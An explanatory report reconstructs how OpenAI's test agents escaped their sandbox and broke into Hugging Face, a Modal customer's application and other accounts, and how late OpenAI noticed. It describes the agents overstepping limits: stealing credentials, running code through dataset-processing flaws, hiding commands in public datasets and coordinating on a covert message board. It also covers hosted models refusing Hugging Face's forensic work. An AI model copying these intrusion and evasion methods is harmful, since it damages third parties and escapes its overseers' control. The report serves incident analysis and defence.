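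The agents probably took many more actions than were recovered. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, so the recovered actions average about 25 per agent, which is very few for programs that could run for days. Hugging Face relied heavily on logs from one outside machine, but agents also worked through other routes.

### July 9: a base outside OpenAI

The outside machine was the container running a customer's CyberGym application on Modal. At 03:32 UTC on July 9, an agent posted instructions for attacking the application on the message board. Hugging Face dates the first command with full control of the container to 04:01, but OpenAI dates the first code execution there to 08:30 and full control to 11:34. Hugging Face's time is probably more accurate, because it had logs from the machine itself and OpenAI's times are for the first cases it could confirm.

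The Modal machine was a useful base because the agents could leave files there and come back for them. Each agent worked in a temporary sandbox and had to rebuild its tools whenever the sandbox was reset. The Modal machine had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal network, so the agents still had to find a way in.

### July 10: exposed credentials

At 09:41 UTC on July 10, an agent running the internal research model found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts could upload files, then posted the credentials on the message board. Wijk and colleagues describe the same discovery but report two working credentials. The agent may have tested two before announcing its find, but neither source explains the difference. One working account is enough to upload a dataset, so the difference matters little to the attack.

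Agents also tried to get the data by creating Hugging Face accounts and requesting access to restricted datasets. A few received approval for some datasets, while others got no reply or wanted datasets that were not open to requests. Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. Few recovered actions date from that day, partly because the agents did not yet have a way into Hugging Face's servers.

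### July 11: from reading files to running code

The agent that had found the credentials also found the first weakness. A dataset file can refer to data stored elsewhere, which the dataset worker fetches for the preview. The agent uploaded a dataset file that referred to files on the worker's own disk. According to noze, Hugging Face's software checked references to outside addresses but not to local files, so the worker opened the files and returned their contents in the preview.

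This happened at 04:38 UTC. The worker returned its own settings, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Agents also used the weakness to read the worker's source code. By 05:04, an agent had posted production credentials on the message board. Other agents repeated the technique, and many used it to download private datasets.

At this stage the agents could read from the server but could not run anything on it. They spent the next eleven hours trying to find a way to do so, and meanwhile found other ways to extract information. They made a worker return a small piece of neighbouring memory. They also got a public screenshot service to display data from a worker, then read a set of cloud storage credentials from the image.

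The second major weakness was that Hugging Face's software treated part of a dataset's configuration file as instructions, which let an attacker run commands on the worker. One agent confirmed that this would work but did not run a command. Soon afterwards, at 16:07, an agent used the weakness to run the first known command on a Hugging Face server.

An agent then built a tool for controlling many workers at once. It installed a small program on each compromised worker. The program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The agents therefore never had to connect to the workers directly, and the traffic went to Hugging Face's own site, which a dataset worker has ordinary reasons to contact. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

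Each worker ran in its own container, so controlling a worker did not automatically give the agents control of the node beneath it. But the workers could obtain the node's credentials, which the agents used to request wider access. According to noze, they had full control of a node by 19:53. They then set up eleven nodes to run programs that restarted themselves if stopped.

That evening the agents also collected keys to other company systems. They found one for the company's private code at 19:32 and one for its VPN, the private network through which staff reach internal systems, at 20:18. By 21:06 they had confirmed that a stolen login for the staff messaging platform worked.

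The agents made their most damaging find at 22:43, a credential for a shared service that connected Hugging Face's clusters. The credential carried administrator rights because Hugging Face had set up the service's account incorrectly. noze argues that this error and similar ones turned a limited break-in into a serious one, which fits the sequence of events. The agents got onto the workers through software flaws, but much of their further progress depended on credentials that gave too much access.

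The companies describe the extent of these rights differently. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the credential gave administrator access to several internal clusters. OpenAI writes that an agent used the credential to list about 54 connected destinations and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster, where it only looked around. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI refers to administrative access across multiple clusters. OpenAI may have mentioned only one cluster in the first passage because it was counting only access it could confirm an agent had used.

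OpenAI also concluded that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". "Hardened" overstates how secure these systems were, since one misconfigured account gave access to several clusters. The attack is better evidence that a large group of agents can find ordinary mistakes quickly than that it can defeat a well-defended network.

### July 12: clusters and private data

Most of the agents in the attack, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment around 01:30 UTC on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably stopped them, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The attack then slowed sharply, more than a day before Hugging Face shut it down. The damage might have been considerably worse if those agents had kept running.

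The remaining agents still had the stolen credentials. Early that morning, they created a container in another cluster. The container had access to all the files and programs on the machine it ran on. They then created a container in yet another cluster. This showed they could change Hugging Face's systems as well as read from them.

They also took data connected with the benchmarks. One agent downloaded a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public Hugging Face dataset. The agents had also stolen a key that Hugging Face used to sign login tokens, which let them make valid tokens. An agent used one to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a Hugging Face user's account to the Modal machine. At 17:28 agents used Artifactory to bring the same file into OpenAI's research environment.

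That afternoon the agents collected credentials from more workers in four cloud regions. These included passwords for production databases, further logins for the messaging platform and dozens of keys for other companies' services. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations aimed at stores of credentials and cluster keys, though the agents still got into one collection of 136 keys.

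Late that evening, agents used the stolen VPN key to connect the Modal machine to Hugging Face's private network. The network had 181 enrolled devices, according to noze, which does not report that the agents broke into them. The connection mattered mainly because it got the agents past the network restrictions protecting Hugging Face's source code.

### July 13: source code and the end of the attack

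By 00:50 UTC on July 13, agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, which store a program's code and the history of its changes. A few minutes later they were copying the full history of one repository and encrypted data from the same project. OpenAI describes this copying as "large-scale exfiltration" in its timeline.

One agent also changed code in a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to add the change to the project. This started the project's automatic tests, which ran the agent's code, and the code sent a signal over the network. The change never became part of a product. OpenAI does not say who closed the pull request and deleted the agent's copy of the code.

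This was the closest the agents came to affecting people who use Hugging Face's software. They had permission to change the company's code and had shown that they could start the automatic tests. They might have been able to spread code to users, though no published evidence suggests that they wanted to.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access later on July 13 and asked Modal to lock them out of the customer's machine. Some of the remaining agents did not realise they had been caught. According to Wijk and colleagues, one took an error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another reported on the message board that its Hugging Face login no longer worked.

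### What the agents reached

Hugging Face's most reassuring findings are about changes to its public site and software, but the table below shows that its findings about what the agents read or copied are more limited.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents did | What Hugging Face did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Customer datasets | Accessed five that appeared to be connected with the benchmarks | Access to other customers' models, datasets or applications |
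| Internal database | Read it, including records of dataset searches | Changes or bulk copying |
| Credentials | Took keys for cloud services, code, the VPN and staff messaging | |
| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories and proposed a change | An unauthorised change that reached users |
| Public models, datasets and packages | Used public datasets to store files and pass commands | Tampering with existing public models, datasets or packages |

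Dubach points out that the figure of five datasets covers only the customer content that Hugging Face identified, and leaves out the company's own code, credentials and internal systems, where the agents did most of the damage. He also warns that finding no bulk copying in the logs does not prove that no data was taken. OpenAI's account supports his caution, because it describes large amounts of data leaving Hugging Face's cloud storage, while the finding about bulk copying concerns the internal database.

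noze writes that Hugging Face's review of source code found no unauthorised commits (recorded changes) or branches (separate working copies of a project). But OpenAI describes an agent making a change in a separate copy that somebody later deleted. Hugging Face says, more carefully, that the agents' access did not produce a change that shipped, which is consistent with both accounts.

The agents made changes to Hugging Face's public site. They used exposed accounts to create repositories and publish malicious datasets. OpenAI also says an agent stored private data in an existing public dataset repository, but doesn't say who owned the repository. Hugging Face's finding of "no tampering" probably means that the agents did not alter the models and data that other people rely on.

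### How this compares with the July 21 statement

In its July 21 statement, OpenAI wrote that a model had used "stolen credentials and zero-day vulnerabilities" to find a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers. This was broadly right, although the first credentials were stolen only in a loose sense. Somebody had already exposed them in a public dataset, and the agents used them without permission. The agents later stole production credentials from Hugging Face's own systems.

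"Zero-day" is a reasonable term for the two main weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets, since the company evidently did not know about them. But the agents also used public credentials at the start and a misconfigured account that gave them administrator rights, so the term makes the attack sound more dependent on unusual software flaws than it was.

OpenAI's claim that the models had obtained "test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database" is less well supported. The agents read an internal database, but the only customer records Hugging Face says they read there were operational data about searches. The benchmark files OpenAI later described came from private datasets and a user's account. OpenAI may have used "database" loosely to mean anywhere Hugging Face keeps data.

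It is also unclear whether the agents got any solutions. In an early version of its timeline, which skybrian quotes, Hugging Face wrote that the five datasets contained "ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions". According to Dubach, the company made this wording more cautious on July 30. The later version, which Schneier quotes, refers to five datasets "whose names and files suggest a connection" to the benchmarks' challenges and solutions.

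OpenAI's technical report does not make clear whether the agents obtained answers to their assigned tasks. The benchmark files it names come from the related CyberGym benchmark, but OpenAI does not identify any file as containing those answers. OpenAI writes in one passage that the models "attempted" to steal solutions and in another that the group "successfully completed its objectives". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the METR–Redwood report. The agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues write that activity fell on July 12 partly because the agents had found little of use.

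The agents reached Hugging Face's code, credentials and private network, but nobody has shown that anything they took helped an agent pass the test.

### Modal and the other outside services

News of the Modal intrusion came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement. The victim was one of Modal's customers, although Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) described Modal as a second company the agents had hacked. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the customer had published an "unauthenticated endpoint", an address where anyone on the internet could run code without logging in. In the same comments, which Willison quotes, he said the agents had not compromised Modal's platform or the barriers between its customers.

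This distinction matters to Modal's other customers, because a break-in to the platform could have exposed them too. Anyone could reach the customer's application, but OpenAI's agents still had no permission from its owner to take control of it and use it to attack another company. OpenAI's report does not say whether the customer lost any data.

The public also doesn't know who the customer is. According to Dubach, Hugging Face added on July 30 that an unknown third party had set up the application and labelled it CyberGym, and that it had an opening that the original CyberGym software lacks. The correction was fair to the benchmarks' maintainers, since early descriptions could have suggested that their own systems had let the agents in.

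OpenAI disclosed four outside accounts on July 28. The agents used one as a relay and staging point, and it appears to be the Modal customer's. They stored data in another, which appears to be on a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, a host for software packages and container images. OpenAI does not explicitly make either match. The agents only read information in the other two accounts, which were on services that OpenAI has not named.

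On July 9, agents found the login for the Organization 1 account in a public archive of shared text. They used the account until July 13 to store stolen credentials, data from Hugging Face and files for attacking Artifactory. Some of this material was publicly accessible. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had affected anything else at Organization 1.

HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses more than 500 files that the agents placed in public repositories, where other people could have found some of them. The agents encrypted part of what they stored, which reduced this risk, but agents later found and decrypted some of the stored secrets.

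### Earlier contacts with Hugging Face in May

OpenAI's agents had been misusing Hugging Face accounts for two months before the July attack. On May 13, an agent in a training run with permission to read web pages was looking for the protein database file that another agent had asked about on the first message board. The agent guessed that its task might have come from Hugging Face, searched the site and used a user's exposed token to look for the file.

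On May 26, agents in an unrelated run went further. They found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository. They then built a relay in one of the site's Spaces and used it to send a web search that their own environment was meant to restrict. They also requested access to two restricted benchmark datasets. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting any of this with the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed in July.

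Reuters reported on September 16 that the activity on May 13 might have been more serious than OpenAI had described (full story in Claims Journal, *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026). Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that agents had taken over two user accounts that day and used them to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought the agents were testing parts of the company's network for a way in. They found no sign that the testing had succeeded or that it was part of the July attack.

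OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event in its technical report and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller found. But OpenAI had described one agent using one token to search for a file, while Wiedermann-Moeller described two compromised accounts and an apparent search for weaknesses. OpenAI's timeline also gives May 26 as the date of the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform, which is almost two weeks too late if agents were uploading files to Hugging Face on May 13.

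OpenAI may not have found the uploads in its own investigation. The attribution to its agents looks fairly strong, because Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, both reviewed the evidence and agreed that the agents were responsible. The purpose of the files is less certain. In July the agents also used specially made files to get into Hugging Face, but Reuters does not report that the May files targeted the same weakness.

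Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the probing in May. That is plausible, since the company would have learned that its agents would use strangers' accounts to look for a way into Hugging Face. But OpenAI would also have had to act on the discovery, and on June 27 its responders let a suspicious ExploitGym run continue.

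## When OpenAI found out

OpenAI wrote on July 21 that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but did not say when. The attack on Hugging Face had ended almost six days before OpenAI's alarm went off, and the alarm was about agents attacking OpenAI's own servers.

### What Reuters reported on July 24

Three days after the announcement, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had stopped it and called the FBI. OpenAI staff had found clues in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19, though Reuters could not establish why they were looking. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13. He and three of the unnamed sources said the two companies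 first communicated about it on or around July 20.

An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. The next day OpenAI wrote on X that there were "speculative details circulating", in a post that ITPro reproduces.

OpenAI's technical report does not mention the Reuters article, but the two accounts differ on several details. Reuters dated the first escape attempt to around July 9, but agents had reached the internet in the first minutes of July 8. Reuters also described a single agent, although hundreds took part, and missed an earlier contact between the companies on July 17. OpenAI had written then only as a customer, so Wolf's date is right for the first conversation about OpenAI's role.

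These errors are small, and the first two make the incident look smaller than it was. Reuters was right about the main point, that OpenAI had noticed days late, and OpenAI's dates confirmed this in August. The spokeswoman's reply may have been literally true, but it gave readers a reason to doubt the Reuters report.

A single source told Reuters that monitoring systems "had been disconnected" in some earlier tests, a claim that remains unconfirmed. The wording doesn't make clear whether staff or the models disconnected them, and it would be far more serious if the models did. Reuters could not connect these cases with the July attack, and OpenAI's technical report describes nothing similar.

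### From July 17 to July 20

The day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked the company whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI was asking as an ordinary customer, and neither side seems to have suspected that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, about five in the morning in San Francisco, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity involving the accounts that Artifactory uses to identify itself to other systems. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI says there was no sign of a connection with Hugging Face at that point.

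The investigators then found that agents had been keeping files in a stranger's account at Organization 1, the outside hosting service. On July 20 the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its investigation.

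OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled because of the attack. Until then, each company had only part of the evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this discovery his favourite detail of the affair.

The two companies might have made the connection if they had compared technical evidence on July 17. But neither has said when Hugging Face found the server name, or whether the name clearly identified the server as OpenAI's. A customer asking about its own data would not normally expect to see the victim's forensic records.

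Most of this timeline depends on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's investigation or the July 19 attack, and their remit did not include checking the technical report's claims. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI does not say whether these included the times of the alerts. The date of the link is better supported, because Wolf gave it to Reuters a month before OpenAI published its report.

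### What happened on July 19

Agents in at least two separate test runs were attacking OpenAI's systems that day. In one, agents used a recently published Linux flaw to take control of the machine running Artifactory. In the other, the unreleased model related to Astra regained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI does not say which run set off the alert or which model exploited the Linux flaw, and it does not make clear which agents carried out each of the later steps.

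The times in OpenAI's technical report show that much of the damage came after the alert.

| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Security tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine under Artifactory |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
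| 17:00 | Agents take over connections that other agents use to reach a test target |
| 17:34 | Agents capture the flag for a CyberGym task |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

OpenAI writes that it stopped the runs "shortly after investigating the initial alert". Responders may well have acted quickly once they understood what they were seeing, but by then more than five and a half hours had passed since the alert. That is a long time for agents that had gone from their first command on one Hugging Face server to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

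The secrets the agents read included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, apparently the same tool that had raised the alert. An intruder with these credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, though OpenAI does not report that the agents tried. At 17:11 somebody deleted containers and storage that agents had created in the cluster. OpenAI doesn't say who, but its responders had not yet begun to stop the runs, so the agents may have done it themselves.

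In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to communicate. They also shut down six containers that models had started.

OpenAI reports no alert between July 5 and July 19. In those two weeks its agents escaped, attacked Hugging Face for days and stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign its tokens. On July 9 the company's network controls blocked an agent that was trying to reach the internet from a machine it had taken over, but OpenAI does not say whether the block produced a warning that anyone could have followed up.

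### The warnings OpenAI missed

In late May, weeks before July 8, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what it did with the information.

On June 27, the company's monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program contacts many machines to see which services they are running. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop.

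OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Scanning for targets may have looked like part of the test, since agents in ExploitGym are instructed to attack software. But responders already knew that the agents were using a shared server to reach machines outside their assignment. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to that server the evening before. The agents kept that access for eight more days, and OpenAI learned of it only because the agents overloaded the server.

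The investigation that began on July 5 found the administrator-level compromise. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed hacking tests on July 7. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Two groups of staff had already seen the board, and one had described it accurately eight days earlier, but the information hadn't reached those leaders, so their ignorance is hard to blame on poor detection.

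They might also have found it in the old server's files. OpenAI kept the server's storage when it shut the machine down, so the company presumably still had the agents' messages. These included working methods for getting onto the internet, which agents had started posting on June 26. OpenAI does not say whether anyone read the messages before testing resumed.

It is less certain that acting on these warnings would have prevented the attack. Stopping the run on June 27 could have exposed the administrator accounts a week earlier, but agents escaped again through a different flaw three days after OpenAI found those accounts on July 5. OpenAI could have prevented the attack if it had recognised that the agents were cooperating and would keep looking for ways out. It would then have had a strong reason to cut Artifactory off from the internet, or to keep the tests paused, until it had a safer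 way to supply packages.

Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI says more gently that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That is a fair defence of the team in May, which saw a few odd incidents, but a weaker one for June 27, when responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing and let them continue.

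The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends. That may have affected who was available to make decisions, although OpenAI doesn't offer it as an explanation.

### How the Black Hat account differs

OpenAI had told some of this history three weeks earlier, in its August 5 talk at Black Hat. Reports of the talk make OpenAI's response in early July sound more deliberate than its written accounts do. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had discovered the agents' messages and "shut down the operation". Willison's timeline, built from the video, also lists deleting the messages among OpenAI's actions. According to OpenAI's shorter account of August 26, the board disappeared as a side effect of replacing the server, and the leaders in charge were not aware of it.

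Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) is closer to the written record. It reports that the outage led to an internal investigation, which showed that agents had compromised Artifactory.

Several dates differ as well:

- **Start of the story.** The talk began with a training run that OpenAI launched on May 7. The technical report goes back to April 20, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory.
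- **The July outage.** Willison puts the outage and OpenAI's whole response under July 4. The technical report dates the outage to late that day and the response to July 5 and 6.
- **OpenAI's question to Hugging Face.** Willison lists it under July 16, the day of Hugging Face's announcement, but the technical report dates it to July 17.

These differences don't change the overall picture, and some may come from grouping several events under one date. OpenAI's shorter account does this when it lists the replacement of Artifactory under July 8, although the technical report says the new server came online on July 6. Anyone who reads only the shorter account could miss that OpenAI had restarted its tests before the agents got out again.

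According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI started training a new "highly persistent" model on June 11, a date that isn't in OpenAI's written accounts. This was apparently the model that later drove the attack. It had been in training for only 16 days when responders decided on June 27 to let the ExploitGym run continue.

### Would OpenAI's current monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have caught the "initial relevant activity" and alerted its security team "more than a day" before the break-in.

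Agents first read files on Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on July 11. An alert more than a day earlier could have come as late as the early hours of July 10. By then the agents had been on the internet for two days and had taken over the Modal customer's application, so an alert might have protected Hugging Face but not the Modal customer, the first outside victim. OpenAI does not say which activity would have triggered the alert. If it were confident that an alert would have come at the moment of escape, it would probably have said so, since that would have given about three days' notice.

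Even one day would have been more than enough if staff had reacted as they did on July 19, when they began stopping the runs within six hours, but it would have made no difference if they had reacted as on June 27.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thought OpenAI should have been reading its agents' logs all along. He told Forlini that analysing them "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" and that he was not sure why leading AI companies don't do it. The volume of data may be part of the reason. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up. But OpenAI was already using automated monitors elsewhere, and they are designed to deal with that problem.

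### How late OpenAI was

OpenAI first noticed the July activity on July 19, and on July 20 it recognised that its agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. The delays below are in calendar days.

| Counted from | To the alert | To the link with Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' renewed access to the internet, July 8 | 11 days | 12 days |
| First files read on Hugging Face's servers, July 11 | 8 days | 9 days |
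| Last recorded action in the attack, July 13 | 6 days | 7 days |
| Hugging Face's announcement, July 16 | 3 days | 4 days |

These figures leave out May. Reuters reported in September that agents had already taken over Hugging Face accounts and probed the site that month. OpenAI has not said when it found out about the May activity.

In context, "this anomalous activity" in the July 21 sentence means the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had discovered and stopped by itself. OpenAI had found a later attack on a different target, carried out at least partly by a model that was not involved in the first. The sentence is accurate if it refers only to July 19. OpenAI's own tool raised that alert, and its staff traced the activity to ExploitGym without an outside tip.

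The statement may have treated everything the agents did as one incident, but the sentence still credited OpenAI with detecting an attack that the company had missed.

OpenAI was also lucky to find out when it did. The July 19 alert led its staff to examine an outside account, where they found the credentials that led them to Hugging Face. If the agents had not touched OpenAI's servers that weekend, the company might have gone on thinking that its only connection to the break-in was as a Hugging Face customer. Hugging Face could eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI, but there is no sign that it had done so by July 20.

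## How Hugging Face responded

By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials on July 20, Hugging Face had locked the agents out and published its first account of the attack. It had also found that the commercial AI models it tried first would not do much of the investigation. Its public argument over the following weeks was based largely on that experience.

### Detection and clean-up

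Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security warnings, most of which are harmless. Hugging Face wrote that it recognised the attack by connecting several of these warnings.

The method worked, but not quickly. Agents first read files on a dataset worker early on Saturday, July 11, and took their last recorded action almost 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face said it had since improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a staff member within minutes, "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend warnings had not been getting through promptly. Even so, Hugging Face caught the intruder much faster than OpenAI did.

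Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, removed the attacker's programs from its clusters and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It replaced the credentials it knew the attacker had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters can run; the agents had started their own containers in two clusters. Hugging Face did not say on July 16 whether it had corrected the misconfigured account that gave the agents administrator rights.

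It is unclear whether Hugging Face had replaced every stolen credential by July 20. Willison, summarising OpenAI's Black Hat talk, reports that Hugging Face said the credentials OpenAI asked about were already revoked. OpenAI wrote only that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI doesn't say how many it had found, so some may still have worked a week after the attack.

### How much it rebuilt

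Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The figure comes from a post-mortem that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, published in late July with input from Hugging Face. That input makes the figure credible, but it is still second-hand. Hugging Face's own July 16 post mentioned rebuilding only "the compromised nodes" and gave no fraction.

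The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across Hugging Face's machines, and staff struggled to distinguish it from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Staff rebuilt any system they had doubts about. This was sensible, because overlooking one real rootkit could have let the intruder back in. The rebuilds therefore don't mean that the agents controlled a third of the company's systems.

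SANS, a security training organisation, repeats the figure and adds that, according to Hugging Face, the attacker took no user data. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI later reported that an agent had downloaded a private file from a Hugging Face user's account.

### The models that refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events using leading commercial models that run on their providers' servers. This required sending the models large amounts of real attack code and commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, according to Hugging Face, they could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out.

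Hugging Face did not name the models on July 16. In its later timeline, it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reports. That wording suggests they did some of the work, whereas Hugging Face had first written that the approach "did not work". Hugging Face had also referred to "providers" in the plural, so it may have tried other companies' models.

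The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Agents using GLM-5.2 went through the whole log and produced the timeline, the list of affected credentials, and a set of technical traces that could help identify the same attacker elsewhere.

By running the model itself, Hugging Face also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, on its own systems. Using a commercial model would have required sending that material to another company while Hugging Face was still working out which credentials were at risk.

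TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the breach. Hugging Face's July 16 post describes using the model only for forensic work, though a list of stolen credentials would have shown staff which ones to replace. Hugging Face did not say there how long the refusals delayed the work, so it is hard to judge whether they did any damage beyond inconvenience.

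### Should the models have refused?

Hugging Face called it an asymmetry that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while the company's own investigation was hindered by one. It advised other defenders to choose and test in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. But it said this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was sharing its experience with the providers.

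Hugging Face wrote this before it knew who had attacked it. The attacking agents had so few restraints because OpenAI had reduced them for a test. A criminal could not have rented the internal research model at all, let alone with reduced restraints. So although the incident is a good example of safeguards hindering a defender, it is weak evidence that they fail to hinder attackers.

There is also a good case for the refusals. A provider can read a request but usually can't verify who sent it or why. An investigator who wants to know what attack code does may send the same request as a criminal who wants to get stolen code working. Anyone can claim to be responding to an emergency, so a safeguard that accepted that claim would be easy to defeat.

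Open-weight models do not remove the risk either, because criminals can download the same model and no provider can cut them off. Hugging Face's list of suspects on July 16 had included an open-weight model.

Providers could reduce the problem by checking security teams in advance, as OpenAI does through its trusted access programme. Hugging Face joined only after the attack, but joining earlier would not have stopped Anthropic's models from refusing its requests, and it would still have had to send its logs to an outside company. The advice to keep a model in-house therefore makes sense even if providers get much better at recognising defenders.

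Others in the industry shared the concern. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that its writer's team recently had an experience like Hugging Face's with closed models. Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model* quotes Gadi Evron, who runs the security company Knostic and advises the Cloud Security Alliance, calling for prioritizing access to models with hacking ability, "both commercial and open weight".

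The advice is harder for a small company to follow. One reader commented under Hugging Face's post that Hugging Face had powerful processors to spare, and asked whether businesses without them were defenceless. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of NVIDIA's Spark desktop computers. Even if that is right, a company still needs someone who can set up the model and knows what to ask it, and few companies have as much practice at that as Hugging Face.

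### The technical timeline

The Stack, a technology news site, called Hugging Face's July 16 report "detail-thin". The July 27 timeline was much fuller and ran to 23 pages when Forlini printed it. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face said it published the details "because the technique matters more than the incident".

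Hugging Face's main lesson for defenders, in a passage that Willison quotes, was that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive". Because an agent can try so many routes, it is more likely to find a small mistake that would once have gone unnoticed. The agent also leaves far more evidence to read afterwards.

The timeline relies largely on logs from the outside machine that the agents used as a base. Those logs did not cover the inside of OpenAI's network, so the timeline's short account of the escape through a package proxy presumably came from OpenAI, which contributed to the timeline. It does not independently confirm OpenAI's account.

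Within days Hugging Face corrected the timeline's account of Modal, the length of the intrusion and the contents of the five datasets. Forlini wrote that it had made the Modal correction "quietly". Dubach is more forgiving and argues that the public account changed because the evidence did. That is a good defence of the July 16 post, which Hugging Face wrote while it was still investigating, but it is less convincing for the statements about Modal, since Hugging Face could presumably have checked the wording with Modal before publishing.

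### From thanks to demands

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was conciliatory at first. On July 21 he said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. Nothing published since suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack, but his remark did not address whether the company had been careless.

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline, similarly told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent the cloud service a request that could have destroyed something, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

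This fits the METR–Redwood report, which describes an agent that decided not to use a key to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. But an intruder can also use a simulated request to learn what a stolen credential allows, so caution may not have been the agents' only reason. They were much less restrained about copying private code and data.

In the friendly quote he gave for OpenAI's July 21 statement, Delangue also called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Four days later, after meeting OpenAI executives, he said on X that he had asked the company for two things.

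One was what he called "radical transparency". He wanted OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they had done, so that any researcher could study them. The other was $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defences against cyberattacks. In a post that ITPro quotes, he wrote that the "first autonomous agent cyber attack is an unprecedented event" and that it "deserves an unprecedented response".

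Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power, rather than cash, for a community of developers. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, joked that he had "issued an invoice". The request was about 250 times the value of the computing that OpenAI gave the METR–Redwood investigators.

Whether Delangue's request was reasonable depends partly on what went wrong. Some security researchers blamed human error in setting up OpenAI's test, according to TechSpot. If they are right, it would make more sense for OpenAI to fix its tests and pay for the damage than to fund research for the whole industry. The request makes more sense if attacks like this become common, as OpenAI predicted on July 21.

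### What OpenAI gave

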